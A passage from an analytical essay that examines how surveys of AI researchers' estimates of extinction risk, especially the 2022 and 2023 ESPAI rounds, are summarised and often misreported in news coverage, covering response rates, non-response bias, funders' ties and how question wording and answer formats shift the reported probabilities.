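| ESPAI, impact question | "Extremely bad", with extinction as an example | HLMI, assuming that it will exist | None | Chance |
| ESPAI, general question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI advances | None | Chance |
| ESPAI, loss-of-control question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control AI | None | Chance |
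| ESPAI, hundred-year question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI advances | 100 years | Chance |
| Karger and colleagues | Extinction | AI | 2100 | Chance |
| Michael and colleagues | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war | Decisions by AI systems | This century | Agree or disagree that it is plausible |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Each of 24 risks separately | Late 2030 | Chance |

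The definition of the outcome can greatly affect the number. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, including one by Karger and colleagues in which a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people to count. Forecasters in those tournaments gave chances of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, the highest of which is about a sixtieth of 21.5 percent. The participants and questions also differed, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole gap.

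Each figure in the study also covers only one risk. The University of Queensland (2026) combined them in its press release, reporting that experts see "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" over the next five years. This is correct as a minimum, since the figure for one risk alone is 21.5 percent, but it doesn't estimate the overall chance. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes happens, and they warn readers not to infer it from the separate figures. With 18 risks of 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent and 10 percent if they could only happen together.

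Axios gave its readers the definition at first. Its July article, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), explained that a catastrophic outcome could mean more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On September 9, the day after Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill off humanity, Scribner (2026) used a July chart of the study's results in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The chart appears under the heading "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and shows a 21.5 percent likelihood of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030.

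Neither the chart's description nor the text around it explains what counts as catastrophic, so a reader could reasonably conclude that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI killing everyone within five years. The only hint otherwise is the chart's lowest figure, 12.8 percent for false information, which is hard to imagine killing everyone. Further down, Scribner explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society, but that passage is about individuals' estimates. The chart's credit links to an article by MIT's Sloan business school rather than to the study.

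Most of the apparent change from the 5 percent of January 2024 could come from replacing extinction with a $100 billion loss. Someone who remembered the earlier figure might instead think that researchers had become four times as worried and now expected extinction by 2030. A one-sentence definition is enough to prevent this mistake, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on the same study, gives it in the second sentence.

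## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk

The best-known retelling of ESPAI is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI makes humanity extinct. This claim comes from the 2022 round and spread in the spring of 2023. Critics soon objected that only 3 or 4 percent of the people invited had answered the question behind it. The claim is close to what respondents answered, though most versions get some details wrong. The critics' percentage comes from a misunderstanding of how the survey worked.

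### From the survey to the slogan

Katja Grace announced the results on August 4, 2022, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* She wrote that "48% of respondents gave at least 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome", and that another 25 percent put the chance at 0. She found it weird that the median was higher for loss of control than for AI in general, and guessed that this might only be because different people had answered the two questions.

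Grace didn't write that half of AI researchers held any particular belief, but she shortened the outcome in her main text and left the words about disempowerment to footnotes. She called the outcome "x-risk" (existential risk) for one question and "human extinction" for the other. A commenter pointed out that both terms stood for the same thing. Before checking the wording, the commenter had assumed that "x-risk" had the higher median because it was the broader category.

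The fuller account, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives the complete questions. It suggests another explanation for the odd medians, the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general category that includes it. By May 2023, the page's list of notable citations of the survey had ten entries, five of them from the New York Times.

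The familiar wording of the claim comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology. Both had appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media. In *The AI Dilemma*, a talk they gave at a private gathering in San Francisco on March 9, 2023, they said that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction through "our inability to control AI". They repeated the figure and compared the researchers to engineers who doubt their own aeroplane.

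This version follows the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10 percent. It omits disempowerment and describes the people who answered as AI researchers in general. The setting could also mislead, because the talk was mostly about more immediate problems, such as cloned voices and faked identity documents. Harris and Raskin told the audience that they were not there to talk about an "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI smarter than humans kills everyone, although they called it a real concern and had opened with a statistic about something very similar.

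The talk was the culmination of presentations to heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the page for the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. The video, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), went online on April 5 and has had about 3.4 million views. Its description cites the 2022 survey and encourages viewers to ask their political representatives for hearings on AI risk.

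The New York Times published the next version of the claim on March 24, between the talk and the video. In their essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them gave future AI systems at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

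The essay describes the outcome more accurately than the talk but gets other things wrong. Its "over 700" refers to all 738 people who took part in the survey, but each extinction question went to fewer than a quarter of them. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, regardless of employer, and didn't select people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". "Top" is also generous, since one paper was enough for an invitation.

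The essay also left out the inability to control AI, so the cause it described was the one in the general question. The median answer to that question was 5 percent. With 149 answers, a median of 5 means at most 74 people, just under half, gave 10 percent or more. "Half" may therefore be nearly right for the general question too, but the 10 percent median comes from the question about inability to control AI.

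The presenter Lester Holt gave a more accurate version in an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin. According to the transcript, posted online as *Video Link*, he said that "nearly half" of the AI researchers in a survey saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI could eventually lead to an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This fairly summarizes the 48 percent on the impact question, but leaves out the assumption that HLMI will exist.

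Other writers then drew on the talk and the essay. Stuff's April 17 column *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quoted the essay's sentence but described the respondents as "700 AI academics and researchers". This description was more accurate because it left out "top" and the leading companies, but 700 was still the wrong number of respondents for the question.

Eight days later the physicist Max Tegmark made the claim in a Time magazine article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He then cited a recent survey in which, he wrote, "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance" of the same outcome. Later in the article he called the same group "half of all AI researchers". Both sentences link to the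 AI Impacts page and omit disempowerment. Futurism, a technology news site, repeated the first sentence.

The shortest version of the claim, BroBible's headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, keeps the "half" from the talk but drops the 10 percent, although the article quotes the full sentence. Without that threshold, "half" is too low, because only 25 percent of respondents to the impact question gave extremely bad outcomes a 0 percent chance. About three-quarters therefore believed such an outcome *could* happen.

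People who worry about AI risk also used the claim among themselves. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* quoted it as saying that researchers' relaxed behaviour doesn't fit with "half of us think there's a 10+% chance" that "our work" ends in an existential catastrophe. The commenter questioned whether the survey supported this. AI Impacts had asked about future AI advances in general, so a respondent who works on, say, medical images could give a high number without thinking their own work dangerous.

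By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* had reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. This is one man's estimate, with a ten-year deadline that none of the ESPAI questions had, but someone who remembers the slogan could easily take it as the same figure.

The table compares the main versions with the 2022 survey.

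| Version | Whose view | Outcome | Cause | Closest result in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, August 2022 | 48% of respondents | Extremely bad outcome | Advanced AI | Impact question: 48% gave 10% or more |
| Harris and Raskin, March 9, 2023 | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | Inability to control AI | Loss-of-control question: median 10% |
| Harari and colleagues, March 24, 2023 | Half of over 700 "top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems | General question: median 5% |
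| NBC interview, in *Video Link* | Nearly half of AI researchers in a survey | Extremely bad outcome like extinction | AI | Impact question: 48% gave 10% or more |
| Tegmark, April 25, 2023 | Half of AI researchers, then half of *all* AI researchers | Extinction | AI | General question: median 5% |
| BroBible, headline | Half of AI researchers, with no probability | Extinction | AI | Impact question: about 75% gave more than 0% |

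### The two results behind the claim

Either of two results from 2022 could support some version of the claim. The 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question gave a median of 10 percent. Of 559 people, 48 percent, or about 268, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

Critics often give the first result as a head count. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that only 81 people put the chance at 10 percent or higher. That is exactly half of the 162 who answered, and it is probably slightly too low. When 162 answers are ranked, the median is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. For the median to be 10 percent, both of those answers were almost certainly 10 percent, so at least 82 people gave 10 percent or more.

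So few answers leave a good deal of room for chance. The usual margin of error for a share p among n people is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a share of one half among 162 people, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 162), or about 8 percentage points either way. If AI Impacts had put the question to everyone who was willing to take the survey, the share giving 10 percent or more could plausibly have been anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. At 42 percent, the median answer would have been below 10 percent, and quite possibly 5 percent, as it was on the general question. The margin for the 48 percent of 559 people is about 4 points, so "nearly half" is a safe description of that result.

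A newspaper could accurately report the first result as "About half of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey question saw at least a 10 percent chance that people will lose control of AI and that this will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad."

The 2023 results make "half" harder to defend as a general summary. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more ranged from 38 to 51 percent across the four questions, so a writer who still says "half" is using the highest figure or rounding up the next highest, 47 percent.

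### Did only 4 percent answer?

The best-known attack on the slogan appeared on May 9, 2023. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, called it a factoid, an invented claim that people take for a fact, because the question behind it had a response rate of 4 percent. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 162 of them answered the loss-of-control question. The division is correct:

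162 / 4,271 ≈ 3.8%.

The general question, with 149 answers, gives about 3.5 percent, which is how the figure sometimes becomes 3 percent.

But this isn't a response rate, because most of the 4,271 never had the choice of answering that question. They received an invitation to the whole survey. Of these, 738 accepted, and

738 / 4,271 ≈ 17%.

The survey software then showed each extinction question to a random subset of participants, so a missing answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone declined to answer. Grace and colleagues report that across the 2022 and 2023 surveys, more than 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it.

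Sundin also divided 162 by 738, which gives 22 percent, and called this low too. That number mostly reflects how many people AI Impacts chose to ask. Suppose all 738 people had answered the question and the team had deleted all but a random 162 answers. The result would be less precise, with a margin of error of 8 points instead of 3.6, but it wouldn't be biased towards worried or unworried researchers.

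Dividing by everyone invited also gives strange results when the survey grows. In 2023, 661 people answered the loss-of-control question, four times as many as in 2022. But AI Impacts had written to 20,066 addresses, so Sundin's method would put the response rate at 3.3 percent, lower than in 2022. If the team had used ten versions of the extinction question that year instead of three, the "response rate" for each would have been about 1 percent, even with the same number of people taking part in the survey.

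Weiss-Blatt avoids this mistake in her Techdirt article, which notes that AI Impacts asked only a small part of the respondents about extinction. She objects to describing 81 people as "half of all AI researchers", of whom there are hundreds of thousands. The small number matters less than it seems, because a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 points whether it represents four thousand people or four hundred thousand. But this sample came from authors at two conferences, so the margin doesn't account for how they might differ from everyone else who works on AI.

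A better argument for a figure below 17 percent is that only 536 of the 738 people who started the 2022 survey finished it, or 73 percent. Everyone was supposed to get the impact question, but only 559 answered it, which is 13 percent of those invited. AI Impacts has replied that hardly anyone dropped out, but it bases this on the 2023 round, in which 95 percent finished, and the slogan came from the 2022 survey.

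The 2022 survey assigned questions at random, except that people who had taken part in the 2016 or 2019 survey received the questions they had answered then, so the team could compare their answers over time. Their surveys were also slightly longer. This exception makes the groups a little less random, though nobody could choose their own question.

Sundin made a fairer point about the hopeful answers to the impact question. Of the 559 people who answered it, 110 gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad one at least that chance. Anyone who tells the public about the second group should be willing to mention the first. But Sundin's summary, that twice as many respondents "believed in a good outcome than a bad one", leaves out both "extremely" and the 50 percent. BroBible's headline made the same kind of omission.

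### What the people who didn't answer might think

The 2022 survey had a 17 percent response rate, so about five out of six people invited didn't take part. If their opinions differ from those of the respondents, the results have non-response bias, but the response rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they differ. Suppose half of the respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more. If half of the non-respondents would have done the same, the figure for everyone invited is also 50 percent. If only a quarter would have, it is 0.17 × 50 + 0.83 × 25, or about 29 percent.

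AI Impacts argues that its response rates are normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 percent and an expected rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruiting had a 4 percent response rate. These comparisons show that the team recruited competently, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

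Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take the 2023 round of the survey after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. If many people declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate concern.

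Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a more ordinary reason. She generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted people who get less email and are more eager to be heard, and who are therefore more junior. She may be right, but in 2023 seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

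A third researcher, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation. His answers are in the data, so people with such objections aren't entirely missing from the sample.

In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that the bias is small, mostly using evidence from 2023. The invitation didn't mention risk. People who opened the survey could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first came up on the third. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 (15 percent) left without answering anything.

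The team also tested whether its name attracted a certain kind of respondent. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about AI. All the logo combinations got response rates of 8 or 9 percent before the later reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

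Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But there can't have been many of them among the respondents, because only 10.3 percent reported having given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer a safety researcher would be expected to choose.

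Grace also has a little evidence about people who refuse on principle. In 2024 the team added a link for people to explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said that one reason was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI progress. Grace thinks such people could make up at most about 10 percent of non-respondents. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent and everyone else resembled the respondents, a share of 50 percent would fall to about 46 percent.

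The same kind of arithmetic shows how much the other possible biases could matter. Each row in the table starts with 50 percent of respondents and applies an assumption deliberately chosen to be unfavorable to the slogan.

| Assumption | Share giving 10 percent or more |
|---|---|
| The 10.3 percent who had thought a great deal about the topic all answered 10 or more, and none of them should count | 44% |
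| The 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and left at once would all have answered below 10 | 42% |
| The 27 percent who didn't finish the 2022 survey would all have answered below 10 | 36% |
| People who didn't take part in 2022 were half as likely as respondents to answer 10 or more | 29% |
| Nobody who didn't take part in 2022 would have answered 10 or more | 9% |

The first three assumptions are extreme, since people leave surveys because they are busy or bored, but even then a third or more of researchers would put the risk at 10 percent or higher. The concern could be rare only if respondents differed greatly from the many people who never opened the survey. The data don't rule this out, but it is unlikely because the invitation was vague and most recipients had no obvious way of knowing that the survey would ask about extinction.

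AI Impacts' best evidence comes from the least engaged respondents, who are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI. The FAQ gives separate results for people who reported having thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment, with the three versions of the question combined, was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

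The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little about AI risks, which is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the overall median. It is weaker support for the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk, which requires half of the answers to be at least 10 percent. If enough people in the group that had thought little answered exactly 5 percent, its median would be 5 whether 45 percent of the group answered 10 or more or only 25 percent did. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher chance, so the share answering 10 percent or more may well be lower among those who had thought less.

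The reply also addresses only the bias from people who took part because they were worried. It can't correct for the absence of people like Dietterich who refused because they disliked the questions.

Uneven participation across demographic groups pushed the results in both directions. In 2023, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have changed the results much. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia took part at 84 percent of the average rate and had higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so a sample with more of them would probably have shown more concern.

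### The organisers' ties to AI safety

Critics also distrust the survey because of who ran and paid for it. Weiss-Blatt points out in Techdirt that MIRI was AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor, meaning it handled the group's money. Other support came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace had written that AI seemed "decently likely to literally destroy humanity". The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts acknowledges that the fund encouraged the project but reports that the money never came because FTX went bankrupt.

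Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money raised for the survey also went to respondents, to encourage as many as possible to take part. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to please a funder. In Scientific American, she added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

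The ties are a good reason to check the survey carefully, and outsiders can, because the questions and anonymised answers are public. Weiss-Blatt analysed the 2022 data and objected to the vague wording, the small groups and the people involved, but she didn't report different numbers from those AI Impacts had published. An organiser's opinions could still influence the choice of questions, and Dietterich objected to that choice, complaining that the survey mostly asks how much people should worry. But the impact question, which produced the 48 percent, also offers three good or neutral outcomes.

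One of Weiss-Blatt's criticisms is now out of date. She wrote that it was no coincidence that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published the 2022 results, and it had published the 2016 survey before she wrote.

She also called on the New York Times and Time to issue corrections. Tegmark's article, which Time last modified in August 2026, still contains both his sentences. A correction to the New York Times essay would be easy to justify because it describes the respondents wrongly. Time could fix most of the problem by replacing "half of AI researchers" with "about half of the researchers who answered" and adding that the question also covered severe disempowerment.

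### Which researchers?

Replacing "respondents" with "AI researchers" generalizes first from those who answered to everyone invited, and then from everyone invited to the whole field. The first step depends on non-response bias. The second depends on who was invited. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts took researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, randomly assigned about half of them to its own survey and the rest to someone else's, and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. This is a fair way to choose among people who published at those conferences, but it excludes anyone who published only elsewhere or not at all.

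The 2023 ESPAI round gives some support for the second step, since authors from the four added venues had similar opinions to authors from the original two. But Margaret Mitchell objected in Scientific American that the list of venues still left out FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI and ethics. Many researchers there study present harms such as discrimination and might well give lower numbers for extinction, but AI Impacts hasn't asked them.

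The choice of experts can greatly change the result. The clearest evidence comes from Karger and colleagues, who put the same extinction question to AI experts, superforecasters and other groups. As Grace and colleagues report, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2 percent, and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75 percent, about twelve times the superforecasters' median. There were only 15 general existential-risk experts, so their figure is uncertain, but even the low end of its likely range, 1.9 percent, is well above the superforecasters' answer.

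A survey from February 2026 covered leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were about to attend a summit on the subject. The organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to have their answers made public. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent.

The lowest answer among the 59 summit respondents was 5 percent, the same as the typical ESPAI respondent's answer. At least three-quarters gave 14 percent or more, so the slogan for this group would have to be that at least three in four experts, rather than half, see a 10 percent risk. Nine people gave 70 percent or more.

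| People asked | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Authors at AI venues (ESPAI), 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

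Some of the gap between 5 and 25 percent comes from the wording of the question. The 2026 question doesn't mention AI, so a respondent could also count nuclear war or an engineered plague. It also covers "permanent" disempowerment without requiring it to be as bad as extinction. One participant put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI advanced quickly in between.

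Who was surveyed probably matters more. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety or be invited to a summit about it, and the organisers warned that their group probably leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously. The leaders have thought about the question much longer than most ESPAI respondents, which may make their estimates better informed. But they also chose their careers partly because of their answer to it, so we should expect their median to be high whether the true risk is high or low.

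## Rough guesses reported as measurements

A retelling can name the right people, the right statistic and the right outcome and still mislead by leaving out how unsure everyone was. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, is a good example. He puts the chance that AI takes over at 10 to 20 percent, but he has repeatedly added that this is a guess. In August 2026, as Scribner reported, he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In an earlier interview, which Fortune covered, he thought nearly all experts could agree only that the chance was very likely above 1 percent and below 99. At another event he gave 20 percent for catastrophic harm within 20 years and called all such numbers gut feelings, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

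The numbers tend to be more prominent than the warnings that they are guesses. TechSpot put the 10 to 20 percent figure in a headline and the words "just a wild guess" in the body. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 covered Hinton's latest BBC interview under the headline *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, which ends with roughly "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering". Hinton's view that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate appeared only in the article itself.

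That same month Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, criticised Hinton's figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton had never presented it as science. He answered that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, as Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

Grace and colleagues also warn that their ESPAI respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. The "5% chance" headlines of January 2024 did not include these warnings.

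### Signs of guesswork in the data

Respondents to the extinction questions seem to have strongly preferred round numbers. Of the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023, 47 percent, or about 621, gave 10 percent or more. The median was 5 percent, so at least 661 people gave 5 percent or less. That leaves at most about 40 people, 3 percent of the group, who gave an answer between 5 and 10 percent.

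On the impact question, 58 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, so 42 percent gave it less. The median was 5 percent, so at least another 8 percent of respondents, more than 200 people, must have answered exactly 5. Many of them probably meant something like "small, but not negligible" rather than a figure between 4 and 6.

Round numbers also make the median look steadier than opinion is. So many people answer the impact question with exactly 5 percent that opinion can shift a good deal before the median changes. Readers could therefore mistake a median of 5 percent in three rounds in a row for a confirmed measurement.

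Another sign that the answers were rough guesses is that the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5 percent for the general question, even though the general question was broader.

In both years, AI Impacts got a median of 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the narrower one. Katja Grace's guess is that this happened only because different people answered the two questions. That is more plausible than it sounds, because the answers cluster at 5 and 10. If half of all researchers would give at least 10 percent on either question, each group's median is roughly a coin toss between 5 and 10, and the pattern would come up about one time in 16. That is unusual enough to keep AI Impacts' other explanation plausible, that a specific story feels more likely than a general one, but not enough to establish it.

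The clearest evidence that the guesses are rough comes from questions about when AI will reach certain milestones. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely each milestone was by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The two formats should produce the same forecast. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

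An even larger gap appeared when the team asked about jobs instead of tasks. The date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, which covers every *task*, was 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are almost 70 years apart. They mention that only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

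Grace and colleagues conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in answers, even the combined answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide. Repeating a question in the same words can still show that opinion has moved, even when the answers are a poor guide to the true date. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

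### A risk of 1 in 50 or 1 in 30 million

A survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a much larger difference than the doubling from 17 to 34 years. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The results first came out in July 2023, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and later in a journal article by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

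The tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. These medians are uncertain because the groups were small. Grace and colleagues quote 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters and 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts. Individual answers varied far more, with the highest superforecaster estimate about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

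The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

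| Group and format | Median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, percentages | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| College graduates, percentages | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 0.38% | 1 in 263 |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median fell by a factor of 600,000. They look about five times as worried as the superforecasters in one format, but in the other they consider extinction from AI a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president.

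The follow-up changed both the format, to "1 in X", and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop. Reading about lightning may lead people to choose a very large X, while seeing a percent sign may make them think of whole numbers from 1 to 99. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group the lightning example as 0.0003 percent and another group "1 in X" with more ordinary examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

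It is also unclear how far the result applies to specialists. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be much weaker and still be large. Even a thousandfold drop would turn the AI experts' 3 percent into about 1 in 33,000.

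### Does "5 percent" mean 5 percent?

If AI researchers respond to format as the graduates did, ESPAI's 5 percent could represent a risk they would otherwise describe as one in a million. Grace doubts this and gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ.

Rounding can't explain the answers. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Grace wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0s and 1s stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

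This is right about rounding, but rounding probably doesn't explain the graduates' answers. Their median for extinction from *any* cause was 5 percent in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. Probably few of them had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up to 5. They more likely had no particular number in mind until they were asked for one.

Grace also argues that if answers of 5 percent really meant less than 1, the higher answers would be hard to explain. It would be strange if researchers who answered 10 or 50 percent were also confused and trying to enter tiny numbers, or if many researchers believed the risk was above 10 percent but very few believed it was around 5.

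This is a better argument, although it supports the high answers more than the median. Suppose everyone who wrote 5 or less on the general question meant a tiny fraction of a percent. The median would fall sharply, but 47 percent of respondents would still have given 10 percent or more. A share like that is safer to report than the median if the low answers are the unreliable ones.

She also says that the effect is extreme and surprising, and that she knows of only one study that has observed it. Even if it turned out to be common among people with a mathematical education, their "1 in X" answers would not necessarily be more reliable than their percentages. This is fair, and the low figure deserves no more trust than the high one. But if neither format is more reliable, a reporter has little reason to treat the percentage as what researchers really believe.

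Finally, Grace argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longer about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they would already have seen such examples. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This evidence comes from AI researchers rather than graduates, but it is indirect. People who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it, and most published estimates they come across are in percentages.

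Together the replies make it unlikely that a typical AI researcher's 5 percent would shrink to one in a million, but it could still drop to 1 percent or 0.1 percent. AI Impacts could test this fairly easily, since it already gives randomly chosen groups different versions of its questions. It could ask two groups to answer in the form "1 in X" and show examples to only one of them.

### Whether to publish the guesses

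Critics object that a percentage suggests a method that doesn't exist. Anyone can test a weather forecaster's 5 percent chances of rain by collecting a few hundred of them and checking whether it rained on about 5 percent of those days. Nobody can do this for human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that he didn't think most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and respondents didn't have to back up their predictions. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

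Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of or when. He considers such vague notions dangerous because they distract from more urgent problems AI is already causing.

Grace gives two reasons to publish the answers anyway. First, even unreliable guesses show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed or claimed that none do, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is betting on how large the harms and benefits will be. Grace thinks that when there are no trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

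The first reason is stronger because it relies on the numbers only as evidence of opinion. A researcher who writes 10 percent isn't confident that AI is safe, even if 10 percent is far from the truth. The survey also has evidence of concern that doesn't depend on probabilities, which can shrink by a factor of 600,000 when the answer format changes from a percentage to "1 in X". In 2023, 54 percent of respondents rated one central worry about advanced AI, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

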